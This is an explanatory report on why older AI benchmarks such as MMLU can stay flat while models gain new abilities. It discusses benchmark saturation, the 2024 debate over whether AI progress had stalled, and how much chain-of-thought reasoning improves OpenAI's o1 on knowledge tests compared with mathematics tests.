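# Why older AI benchmarks can stay flat while AI systems gain new capabilities

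## What does a benchmark score measure, and what can a flat score mean?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Most of these models are large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and observers plot the scores of successive models to judge the pace of AI progress. A score depends on the tasks as well as the model, so a flat line can mean that progress has slowed, but it can also appear when models gain abilities that hardly any of the tasks require.

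*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and describes each as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. The phenomenon is usually abstract, such as "reasoning", and nobody can observe it directly. A benchmark's questions are a sample of the many that could have been written, and the sample may be unrepresentative. The paper's example is the AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how well it handles large numbers.

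### Four tests, with an item from each

The example items below are invented, in the style of the real ones.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a knowledge test. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, many of them from practice exams that were free online. An item might run:

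> Which settlement ended the Thirty Years' War? (A) Utrecht (B) Westphalia (C) Tordesillas (D) Versailles

The answer is B. In the original set-up, the software puts up to five solved examples before the question, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and takes whichever of the four letters the model assigns the highest probability, so the model writes no explanation. Random guessing scores 25%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated, partly by educated guess, that experts would score about 89.8%. They designed the test to measure knowledge that a model acquires in pretraining, the first long phase of training on raw text.

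GSM8K has been the usual test of school mathematics. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues hired people to write its 8,500 word problems and set aside about 1,000 for testing (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

> A library lends 45 books on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. By Friday readers have returned 60 of them. How many are still out?

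Only the final number (75) counts towards the score.

HumanEval is a set of 164 short coding exercises that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wrote by hand, so that models would not already have met the solutions in public code. The model gets the first line of a Python function and a description, and has to supply the rest:

```
def longest_gap(days):
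    """Return the largest difference between neighbours in a sorted list.
    >>> longest_gap([1, 4, 6])
    3
    """
```

The scorer then runs the function against an average of 7.7 checks per problem. Chen and colleagues reported the result as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes every check. They estimated it by drawing n attempts, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Their own model, Codex, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred, so scores plotted over time are comparable only if they use the same scoring rule.

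*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests models on real software repairs instead of exercises. It contains 2,294 problem reports from 12 popular Python projects, each paired with the fix that the project's programmers eventually accepted. For example, a user of a calendar library might report that exported all-day events land one day early for anyone west of Greenwich. The model receives the report and the whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and must produce an edit. In the calendar example, it would have to find the code that turns a date into midnight Greenwich time and then into local time, but the report gives no hint of where that code is. The edit succeeds if the checks that failed before the fix now pass and the checks that covered the rest of the software still do. The accepted human fixes change about 33 lines on average. In the paper's main comparison, the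 best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the problems.

This report calls MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval legacy benchmarks because they are tests for models that answer immediately in text, and people kept using them after the models changed.

### Reasoning models, agents and harnesses

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes out before answering. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece can draw on the earlier ones, so the written steps work rather like scratch paper. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) showed that a suitable prompt can make a large model write these steps without further training. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the technique raised accuracy on GSM8K from 16% to 47%. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier trained a mid-sized model to give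 only the final answer, and its score fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Developers can go further than prompting by using reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to make a model write a long chain of thought before it answers. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model.

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed loop in which the system observes its surroundings, tracks its progress through the task, decides, acts, and adjusts to what happened. Answering a single question with a single reply involves no such loop. The software that makes the loop possible, called the harness, determines what information reaches the model, which actions the model may take, what the system stores between steps, and how it catches errors. The paper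 therefore treats an agent as a model plus a harness, and an agent's test score measures the two together.

The software around a model can change its score, even without a full agent. In the first SWE-bench runs, a simple keyword search picked out some files, and the model wrote its edit from those. When Jimenez and colleagues instead gave Claude 2 exactly the files that the human fix had changed, its success rate on the same issues rose from 1.96% to 4.8%. Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show its full ability, and poor elicitation can keep a score low for years.

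### Saturation and stagnation

Suppose that several successive models get roughly the same score on some test, under the same rules. Four different things could be going on:

- The models did not improve.
- The test is saturated: the models have reached the top of it and have nowhere left to go.
- The models have stalled partway up.
- The models improved at something for which the test has few items.

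Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish saturation from stagnation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when evaluators cannot statistically tell the top models apart and those models are close to the highest score that could realistically be expected. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark has stagnated. The realistic maximum can be lower than 100% because most tests contain some faulty items. (Cobbe and colleagues estimate that under 2 percent of GSM8K problems are broken.) This definition compares the best models at one moment, whereas a flat line shows scores over time, but a new model that only ties with its predecessors both keeps the line flat and leaves the top models indistinguishable.

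To decide whether the top models are tied, Akhtar and colleagues take the scores of the best five, from s₁ down to s₅. A score s on n questions has a standard error of about √(s(1 − s)/n), which is roughly how far it would wobble if someone drew a fresh set of questions. They replace n with a smaller "effective" number, by default √n, so that enormous tests do not swamp the comparison. They then work out the standard error of the gap between first and fifth:

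SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )

The models count as tied if the gap s₁ − s₅ is at most 1.96 times SE. A graded measure, the saturation index, is exp(−R²), where R is the gap divided by SE. The index is 1 for an exact tie and close to 0 for a wide spread.

Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth 88% on a test of 10,000 questions. The effective size is √10,000, or 100, so SE is about 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, which Akhtar and colleagues label "high". With the full 10,000 in the formula, SE falls to 0.44 points, R rises to 4.5 and the index drops almost to zero. The verdict on a single benchmark therefore depends heavily on the convention of using √n as the effective size. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead as a sensitivity check, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band. The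 index is therefore much better for judging whether one test is more compressed than another than for declaring a particular test finished.

The index also doesn't include the test's ceiling. If the same five models scored between 28% and 30%, the index would be 0.91, higher than before, although most of the test would still be unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling and acknowledge that a high index with low scores is a sign of stagnation. Distinguishing stagnation from scores near the ceiling requires looking at the level of the scores as well as their spread.

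Stagnation also doesn't show why models have stopped improving on a benchmark. Akhtar and colleagues list limits of the models themselves, noise in the evaluation, flaws in the benchmark, and insufficient sensitivity as possible causes. Stagnation can also be temporary. In slides for the same work, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, as a case where stagnation ended after changes in how models work.

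### When a test leaves something out

Psychologists and examiners studied the problem of narrow tests decades before AI researchers needed to. They use the word "construct" for the trait a test is supposed to measure. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, used the term "construct underrepresentation" for a test that omits important parts of the construct. The opposite fault is "construct-irrelevant variance", where scores vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, as when a history exam is written in such difficult prose that it ends up testing reading.

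Messick treats validity as a property of how people interpret a test score rather than of the test itself. MMLU covers a broad range of knowledge from pretraining, so its scores are more valid as a measure of that knowledge than as a measure of AI systems' general capability, which includes much of what an agent does that MMLU leaves out.

Underrepresentation can inflate a score or hide an improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of trials that measure only the part of the work that an AI tool makes easier, which would make the tool look better than it is. A score can stay flat in the reverse case, when the test omits the part that has improved. Tests of agents can have gaps too. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark for "agentic tool use" that covers only the behaviour that is easiest to score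 automatically, such as whether calls to other software succeed.

A test is insensitive to a capability when few of its items require it, so a large change in the capability changes the score only a little. If 5% of the items require long reasoning, and a new model gets 80% of those right where the old one got 20%, that gain raises the total score by three percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise on a small test.

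### How to tell the causes apart

Saturation is the easiest explanation to check. Scores are near the top, and every model tends to miss the same few questions. If those questions have wrong answer keys or ambiguous wording, models have little room left to improve on the test. The next step is to give the same models harder questions of the same kind. If their scores spread out, the old test had become too easy.

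When models have stopped improving at the ability a benchmark tests, they score well below the maximum and miss valid questions that people can solve. Their scores on new questions testing the same ability don't improve either, though their scores on tests of other abilities may still be rising. Before concluding that models have stalled, evaluators should repeat the runs or add questions, because noise can hide a small improvement.

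If models tie on an old benchmark but score differently on another test that requires the ability the benchmark is suspected of missing, that is good evidence that the benchmark is insensitive to that ability. But scores on the second test can also differ for irrelevant reasons, such as a better harness for one model, more attempts, or an awkward answer format. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require output formats that can be difficult in themselves. The comparison therefore needs the same models under the same conditions, and it is more convincing if several tests of the ability agree.

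Evaluators can also compare items within the old test. If scores rose on the items that require the ability but not on the rest, the average hid a real gain. This comparison requires results for each question, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that nobody can work out what drives a score without them. A more direct method is to test the model with and without the ability. Messick thought that studies of how scores respond to experimental changes were probably more illuminating than the usual correlations between tests. In the GSM8K experiment by Cobbe and colleagues, for example, the model's score fell by three-quarters when it answered without written steps, so the test was very sensitive to those steps for that model. A test whose score hardly changes when the steps are removed is a poor measure of progress in chain of thought.

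These causes can overlap. A set of coding exercises may be saturated as a test of writing short functions and may also never have tested whether a system can repair a large codebase. Harder exercises of the same kind would fix the saturation but still wouldn't test codebase repair.

The last possible explanation is that the models did not improve. Supporting it would take flat scores on several tests that cover different abilities and leave room for higher scores, with equally good elicitation throughout. This is the hardest of the four explanations to establish, because one well-run test on which newer models score higher would refute it, while any number of flat tests might have missed the same improvement. Researchers often skip even basic comparisons. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 35.2% compared results with other benchmarks of similar phenomena, and 16% used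 uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

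## Why did AI progress look flat in 2024?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was so much better than GPT-3 that many people expected the next big model to make a similar leap. By the spring of 2024, OpenAI had released updated versions of GPT-4 and other companies had caught up with it, but nobody had clearly passed it. Some observers concluded that language models were approaching their limits.

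### The argument in April 2024

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, the technology behind language models, made this case in April 2024 in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He was answering Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had written that the capabilities of these models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study behind that figure had measured the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which had halved about every eight months. That left open whether the best models were getting better.

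Marcus looked for a test with scores going back several generations of GPT models. He could find no GPT-2 or GPT-3 results for many tests, but MMLU, a four-option knowledge test, had results for both. His plot showed a huge jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3, another from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and then very little from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had just released. He called this "tentative evidence" of diminishing returns.

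Marcus also raised an objection to his own argument. A model that already gets 85% on MMLU can't gain another 30 points, a problem statisticians call "restriction of range" because the scale leaves scores little room to spread. He guessed that the practical ceiling might be 95%, because benchmarks are imperfect and a perfect score might just mean that a model had memorised the answers. He suspected that models hadn't reached it yet. But by his figures only about ten points were left, so even a very large improvement could have raised scores only slightly.

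The plot also compares unequal stretches of time. Almost three years separated GPT-3 from GPT-4, whereas GPT-4 Turbo came 13 months after GPT-4. If scores had been climbing at a perfectly steady rate, the last step would still have been less than half as high as the one before. Marcus suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, which would make it a fairer comparison between generations, but he offered no evidence for this. (In Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, more frequent releases are also the explanation for why GPT-5 disappointed some people when it finally came out.)

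To avoid the ceiling, Marcus used Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four hidden groups. He estimated that bright people could score 90% or more, and models were far below that. The scores, from Lech Mazur, rose a lot from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 but only modestly from GPT-4 to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. This is better evidence than the MMLU plot because a ceiling can't explain the small gain. Still, Connections is a single word game, and a stall there could reflect the particular kind of trial and error it rewards.

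Marcus also noted that between five and seven recent models were on a par with GPT-4 and none was decisively ahead. We'd expect this if every company had run into the same limit, but also if rivals were catching up with a leader that hadn't yet released its next model. He added that the faults he had complained about in 2022, such as invented facts and silly mistakes, were still there.

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, reached a similar view that June, partly because of Marcus's post. He predicted that the next generation of models would improve on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on its predecessors. He later reprinted his reasons in The Obsolete Newsletter:

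- The year or more since GPT-4 had brought only "marginal improvements".
- People in the laboratories were passing on discouraging rumours.
- Good training data was running out.
- Training a model to predict the next word, and then adjusting it to human feedback, might have built-in limits.
- Many popular benchmarks didn't measure things people care about, such as reasoning over long periods or acting in the world.

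Lovely used the point about benchmarks to argue for pessimism, since models with higher scores might not be much more useful if the tests leave out what matters. Marcus had similarly said that a model could max out every existing benchmark and still have a long way to go. Neither of them inferred instead that models might be improving at things the tests left out. People who ran tests were already worried about the old ones, and in the same month Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, replaced MMLU on its public leaderboard with a harder version.

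### The November reports

Over the weekend of 9 and 10 November 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that improvements in OpenAI's GPT models were slowing. The story concerned an unreleased model code-named Orion. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* quotes the central passages. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff he expected Orion to be significantly better than the company's last flagship model. Some employees who had since used or tested Orion found that it beat earlier models, but that the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It was better at language tasks and perhaps no better at coding.

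OpenAI's researchers blamed a shortage of good training data, among other things. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, the company had trained Orion partly on text written by its older models, and an employee saw a risk that Orion would end up resembling them.

Two days later, Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued (*OpenAI, others seek new path to smarter AI*, 2024). Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left to start a rival company, had until then been perhaps the most influential advocate of bigger pretraining runs.

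Bloomberg followed on 13 November with a story that TechCentral republished. Two people familiar with Orion told Bloomberg that the model had missed OpenAI's targets after a first round of training that ended in September. For example, it did badly on coding questions unlike those in its training data. Three people said Google's next Gemini model was also below internal expectations. Anthropic had trained a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, which one person said scored higher than the older version, but by less than expected given its size and cost.

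These accounts rest almost entirely on anonymous sources, and Bloomberg's gives no scores, so outsiders couldn't tell how far short the models had fallen. But three news organisations had found similar problems at three companies, and the companies didn't clearly deny the reports. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and a Google DeepMind spokesman said only that the company was pleased with its progress, though Altman posted "There is no wall" on X the same week.

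### Two claims about a plateau

The reports gave rise to a lot of talk about AI hitting a wall, much of which ran together two different claims:

- The best AI models had stopped improving, or nearly so.
- Larger pretraining runs were yielding smaller gains than before.

The November reports support the claim about pretraining, which concerns what the industry calls scaling laws. OpenAI researchers first documented these in 2020, when they found that language models improve in a regular way as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of training text and the computing power. In one sense the returns had always been diminishing, because each further step of improvement required developers to multiply these inputs rather than just add to them. In 2024, companies began to get less improvement than they had expected, even after allowing for these diminishing returns.

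Orion and Claude 3.5 Opus were both better than their predecessors, so the best models were still improving. Developers also had other ways to make progress. In September, OpenAI had released a preview of o1, a reasoning model that did far better on hard mathematics and science questions by spending longer on each answer. Bloomberg's story mentions o1, as does nearly every other account from the same month.

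Marcus nevertheless treated the Orion story as proof of his April argument in *CONFIRMED*. He had always mainly argued against the idea that more data and computing power would be enough without a fundamental change of design, and the story did support him on that. He again wrote about "the pure scaling of data and compute" in Fortune (2025). But his evidence in April had been the scores of publicly available models, whereas the new evidence concerned unreleased models and what their makers had hoped for. We can't tell from Orion's disappointing performance whether GPT-4 Turbo's small gain on MMLU reflected a limit of the model or of the test.

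The Decoder wrote that language model development "seems to have hit a ceiling" across the industry. It illustrated this with a chart of MMLU scores, on which open models had closed the gap with the leading commercial ones. MMLU was a poor choice because it was nearly saturated, so the chart would have looked much the same whether or not the leading models were still improving.

I think Strange Loop Canon's December 2024 essay *Is AI hitting a wall* explains much of why so many people treated the two claims as one.

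Before reasoning models, a model that got better at one thing had usually got better at everything else too, and the usual way to get a better model was a bigger pretraining run. A single broad test such as MMLU was therefore a fair proxy for overall progress, and problems with pretraining meant slower progress on everything. Reasoning models, however, improved a great deal on some tasks and hardly at all on others. According to the essay, the gains from pretraining do seem to have stalled, but a big reason AI seemed to have hit a wall is that the standard tests were saturated.

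Within days of the Orion story, Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter that deep learning as a whole didn't seem to be hitting a wall, and that the plateau was in the returns to scaling up pretraining. He also warned against assuming that o1 had solved the problem. OpenAI had published a chart of o1's scores against the computing power it used to answer. The computing axis had no figures and was logarithmic, so each equal gain in score required multiplying the computing power.

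Even the claim about pretraining was uncertain. Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, who are often sceptical of the industry's promises, argued in December that it was too early to declare scaling dead. They accepted that companies had trained larger models and held them back, but thought the reason might be technical problems during training, underwhelming performance or unfinished fine-tuning. They also noted that Sutskever now ran a company with much less money than its rivals, which gave him a motive to say that size no longer mattered. They thought reasonable people could disagree about whether progress as a whole had slowed, because "capability" depends so heavily on how one measures it.

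### Clark's reply and Lovely's change of mind

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. Three days later Jack Clark (2024), in *Import AI 395*, wrote that everyone who had said progress was slowing was wrong. He granted that claims that progress had hit a wall were true "in a very narrow sense", since larger models had been gaining less on challenging benchmarks than their predecessors had. But he thought they were false in a larger sense, because developers could now scale up the computing power a model uses to answer as well as the power they use to train it. He expected the two kinds of scaling to add together, and predicted faster progress in 2025 than in 2024.

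His evidence was that o3 scored 88% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems on which the previous best was 2%. These are large gains on tests where scores still had plenty of room to rise, and Marcus had looked for such gains in April and not found them. However, Clark noted that the top-scoring version of o3 used 170 times as much computing power as the low-scoring one, so some of the improvement came from using far more computing power on each question.

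Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies in the November reports, so he had a commercial interest in the answer. The Decoder's *AI progress in 2025 will be "even more dramatic," says Anthropic co-founder* reports that Claude 3.5 Opus was still on hold, reportedly because its gains didn't justify its running costs. But the model had apparently helped train the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, a large pretraining run that looked like a failure from outside had contributed to a very popular model.

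Models with similar MMLU scores can still differ in ability, as an example in the same issue of Clark's newsletter shows. Microsoft had just released Phi-4, which was small enough to run on a powerful personal computer and scored 84.8%, roughly where Marcus had placed GPT-4. Clark warned readers not to be fooled by such scores, because small models invent more facts and are worse at following detailed instructions. A chart of the best MMLU scores would not have shown that smaller models could now reach about 85%, and a chart of all the scores would have made Phi-4 look as capable as much larger models.

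In The Obsolete Newsletter in January 2025, Lovely quoted his own line about "marginal improvements" since GPT-4 and wrote that he now thought he had been wrong. He changed his mind mainly because of the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI had announced o3 only about three and a half months after o1, and the gains were large.

In *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, published in *TIME*, Lovely (2025) argued that progress had continued but had moved to places where most people couldn't see it. In June 2023 the best model had barely beaten random guessing on the hardest set of PhD-level science questions, and by September 2024 o1 was outscoring human experts. On SWE-bench Verified, a version of the software-repair test checked by human reviewers, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. He also cited an experiment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems,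 gave AI agents and human experts the same new machine-learning tasks. The agents did better when both had two hours. The typical expert did better with more time, although the best agents still beat over a third of the experts at eight hours.

Most people never ask a chatbot to do anything like this. They ask everyday questions, which the older models already handled fairly well, and they notice when a chatbot can't count the letters in "strawberry". Their own experience is therefore an insensitive test of progress. Lovely thought the press had added to the impression that progress was flat. Many mainstream news sites didn't mention o3 in the weeks after the announcement, while the *Wall Street Journal*, *WIRED* and the *New York Times* ran headlines suggesting that AI was slowing down. He worried that politicians would stop paying attention as a result.

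The evidence in the essay is uneven. The science scores are fairly direct evidence of better models, but the rise on SWE-bench Verified also reflects better harnesses, and Lovely credits them with much of the progress in programming. His case that AI was already speeding up science relied on a paper about materials research that MIT later disowned, and *TIME* has since removed the reference. Lovely also conceded that the hidden gains of the previous year might be a smaller leap than the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that there might never be another jump that large.

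## Why does a knowledge test barely move when a model learns to reason at length?

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4o, its flagship at the time. The new model scored eight times as high as GPT-4o on a hard mathematics competition, but only about three points higher on MMLU. Much of this contrast comes from how a test averages over its questions.

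### How a large gain becomes a small one

Suppose we sort a test's questions into kinds. Let w be the share of the test that a kind makes up, and p the model's success rate on it. The change in the score from one model to the next is then

ΔS = w₁Δp₁ + w₂Δp₂ + w₃Δp₃ + …

where Δ means "change in". Each kind of question adds its share multiplied by the change in success on it.

If a test has 1,000 questions and 100 of them need long reasoning, a large improvement on those 100 raises the score only a little. An old model might solve 30 of them and a new model 80. That adds 50 right answers out of 1,000, or 5 points. If 900 of the questions needed long reasoning, the same improvement from 30% to 80% would add 45 points.

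Small losses on the other 900 questions can shrink the increase further. If the new model does two percentage points worse on them, perhaps because longer reasoning leads it to replace some right answers with wrong ones, it loses 18 correct answers there. That offsets part of the 50 it gained, so the overall score rises by only 3.2 points.

The formula is true by arithmetic however we sort the questions, but it explains a flat score only if the new model improved much more on some kinds of question than on others.

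### What o1 gained

The figures below come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). MATH is a set of high-school competition problems, GPQA Diamond is the hard science test that came up in the arguments of late 2024, and o1-preview is the early version of o1 that OpenAI released on the day of the announcement. The last row shows where each model would rank among human contestants in simulated contests from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The other rows show the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with one attempt per question.

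| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0 | 92.3 | 90.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6 | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 85.5 | 94.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3 | 44.6 | 74.4 |
| Codeforces (percentile) | 11 | 62 | 89 |

From GPT-4o to o1, the MMLU score rose by 2.8 points and the AIME score by 65.1. (OpenAI's text gives GPT-4o 12% on AIME and its table gives 9.3%, but the difference is too small to matter here.) If the whole MMLU rise came from questions on which o1 improved as much as it did on MATH, about 34.5 points, those questions would make up only 8% of MMLU.

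The answer format doesn't explain the contrast, because GPQA is also multiple-choice and its score rose by almost 27 points. The number of attempts doesn't explain it either. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o, its AIME score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%, whereas o1 scored 74.4% with a single answer. But o1's answers were long, and OpenAI ran it with the maximum amount of computing power, so the table shows the combined effect of reasoning training and thinking for longer.

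On MMLU, o1-preview also scores 1.5 points higher than o1, the reverse of their order in every other row. That gap is too large to be chance on a test with thousands of questions, but it could come from the set-up. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), the paper that introduced a harder version of the test, compared 24 reasonable ways of wording the prompt and found that the choice typically changed a model's MMLU score by 4 to 5 points, which is more than the entire difference between GPT-4o and o1.

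AIME and GPQA were useful for this comparison because models' scores on them could still rise a lot in 2024. As of late 2026, the strongest models score close to the maximum on both, so neither is much use for tracking further progress in reasoning.

### Was MMLU just too close to its ceiling?

Marcus's worry about the ceiling applies here too, since GPT-4o already scored 88% on MMLU. Perhaps o1 improved as much on MMLU's questions as on AIME's, but the MMLU score had little room to rise.

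We can partly allow for this by comparing odds instead of percentages. At 88%, a model gives 7.3 right answers for every wrong one, and at 90.8% it gives 9.9, so o1 multiplied the odds by about 1.3. On AIME the odds went from 0.1 to 2.9, which is a 28-fold increase. Statisticians usually take the natural logarithm of the odds, so that multiplying them by the same factor counts as the same gain anywhere on the scale:

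gain in log-odds = ln( p₂/(1 − p₂) ) − ln( p₁/(1 − p₁) )

From GPT-4o to o1, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by about 0.3 on MMLU, 1.2 on GPQA, 2.5 on MATH and 3.3 on AIME. A rise of 3.3 on MMLU would have taken o1 to 99.5%.

No model could honestly score 100% on MMLU, because some of the questions are faulty. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 6.49% of them contain errors. If the real ceiling is about 93.5%, o1's log-odds gain on MMLU rises to about 0.7, and the ratio of its AIME gain to its MMLU gain falls from eleven to under five. The correction matters even more for o1-preview, which scored 92.3% on MMLU. Its gain there rises to about 1.6, not far below its gain of 2.1 on AIME. The log-odds comparison therefore depends a good deal on the exact ceiling, which nobody knows to within a point or two.

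Scores that started well below any ceiling are a better check. In OpenAI's table of GPQA scores by subject, GPT-4o got 61.6% in biology and 59.5% in physics, so it had almost the same room to improve in both. o1 got 69.2% in biology and 92.8% in physics, gains of 0.3 and 2.2 in log-odds. This is probably because physics questions involve more calculation and biology questions more recall, although OpenAI doesn't discuss the reason.

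The same breakdown lets us try the formula on a real test. OpenAI doesn't print the share of each subject, but the scores imply that biology makes up about 10% of the test, chemistry 47% and physics 43%. The chemistry score rose by 24.5 points, so the formula gives

0.10 × 7.6 + 0.47 × 24.5 + 0.43 × 33.3 ≈ 26.6

The actual rise was 26.7 points. If GPQA had consisted only of biology, o1 would have looked like a modest update to GPT-4o.

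The biology figure is rough, though. When scored on their most common answer out of 64 to each question, the three models got 63.2%, 73.7% and 68.4% in biology, which matches 12, 14 and 13 right answers out of 19. With so few questions, we can conclude little more than that the gain was much smaller than in physics.

*MMLU-Pro* has evidence from larger tests. To make the harder version, the researchers removed 5,886 MMLU questions that most of a group of small models could answer, added problems from science and mathematics sources, and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. They then ran several models on both tests, once asking for the answer alone and once asking for a chain of thought first:

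| Model | MMLU, answer only | MMLU, with steps | MMLU-Pro, answer only | MMLU-Pro, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2 | 88.7 | 53.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.7 | 86.5 | 48.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 66.6 | 62.7 | 31.5 | 35.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 66.0 | 62.4 | 27.0 | 33.7 |

Writing out the steps raised GPT-4o's score by 1.5 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro. The two small models at the bottom of the table scored only about 66% on MMLU, so they had plenty of room to improve, but writing out the steps lowered their scores on that test while raising them on MMLU-Pro. A ceiling on MMLU scores could explain GPT-4o's small gain, but it can't explain the small models' results. A shortage of MMLU questions that reward written steps can.

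### The 54 subjects out of 57

OpenAI also reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects. This seems to count against the idea that reasoning helps with only a small share of the test, since most of those subjects, such as history, law and psychology, involve little or no calculation.

A subject counts toward the 54 whether o1 got one more question right or fifty more, and we know from the average that the typical gain was small. OpenAI's chart shows only seven of the subjects.

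o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of MMLU's 57 subjects, which is far too lopsided to be luck. If o1 had been no better at most subjects, it would have come out behind in many of them. Either something improved slightly almost everywhere, such as general care in reading the question, or long reasoning helps with questions that don't seem to need it. Researchers can't tell from the MMLU total whether a model improved slightly on every question or a lot on a few. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes the related point that a single accuracy number can't show whether a right answer came from memorised knowledge or from reasoning. Researchers have to look at the individual questions to find out.

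### Which questions reward written steps

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) examined which kinds of tasks benefit from prompting a model to produce a chain of thought. They first reviewed 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, containing 1,218 separate comparisons. Chain of thought added an average of 14.2 points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

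Then they ran their own tests, with 14 models on 20 datasets, and found the same split. Chain of thought raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and 41.6 points on MATH. It made little or no difference on tests of common sense, reading and language understanding, even though people would say many of those questions require reasoning.

MMLU mixes questions that involve calculation with questions that don't. To separate them roughly, Sprague and colleagues sorted the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. As much as 95% of the improvement from chain of thought came from the group with an equals sign. On the rest, models did almost as well when they answered immediately. The sorting depends partly on what the model did, because a model that calculates will write an equals sign.

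To find out why the steps help, the researchers separated planning from execution. They had models turn a word problem into a short Python program, which served as the plan. In one version the model then gave the answer directly, in another it worked through the program step by step, and in a third a computer ran the program instead. A plan alone usually wasn't enough. Models did much better when they also wrote out the execution, and usually better still when the computer ran the program.

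Written steps mainly give a model somewhere to keep intermediate results. This helps with questions about percentages or probabilities, where a model that loses track of an intermediate result gets the answer wrong, but a question about which treaty ended a war has no intermediate results to keep.

Older benchmarks can go flat for different reasons. Models do much better on GSM8K when they write out their steps, and the test stopped being useful because their scores reached the top of its range. OpenAI wrote in its o1 announcement that the best models did so well on GSM8K and MATH that neither test could separate them any more. On MMLU, by contrast, writing out steps could do little to improve answers to most of the questions.

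Sprague and colleagues studied prompted reasoning. They ended by calling for models with more training in reasoning, and the same month OpenAI announced o1, which was trained to reason at greater length and could notice its mistakes and try another approach. The study doesn't show whether trained reasoning also has little effect on performance on knowledge questions.

### Does trained reasoning help with facts?

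Reasoning can raise scores on a knowledge test substantially, and by more than the equals-sign result would suggest. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) compares five open models on MMLU with and without reasoning. The gain was 3.7 points for Qwen3-32B, the largest of them, and between 8.1 and 11.8 points for the others. Part of the gain may come from the scoring, because the researchers took the option the model gave the highest probability when it answered without reasoning, but extracted the answer from the text when it reasoned.

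In log-odds, the five gains range from about 0.2 to 0.6, similar to o1's 0.3. A gain of 0.5 raises the score of a model that starts at 53% by 12 points, but raises the score of one that starts at 88% by only about 4. The ceiling explanation is therefore partly right. Trained reasoning improves MMLU performance modestly, and for the strongest models the ceiling reduces that improvement to a couple of points.

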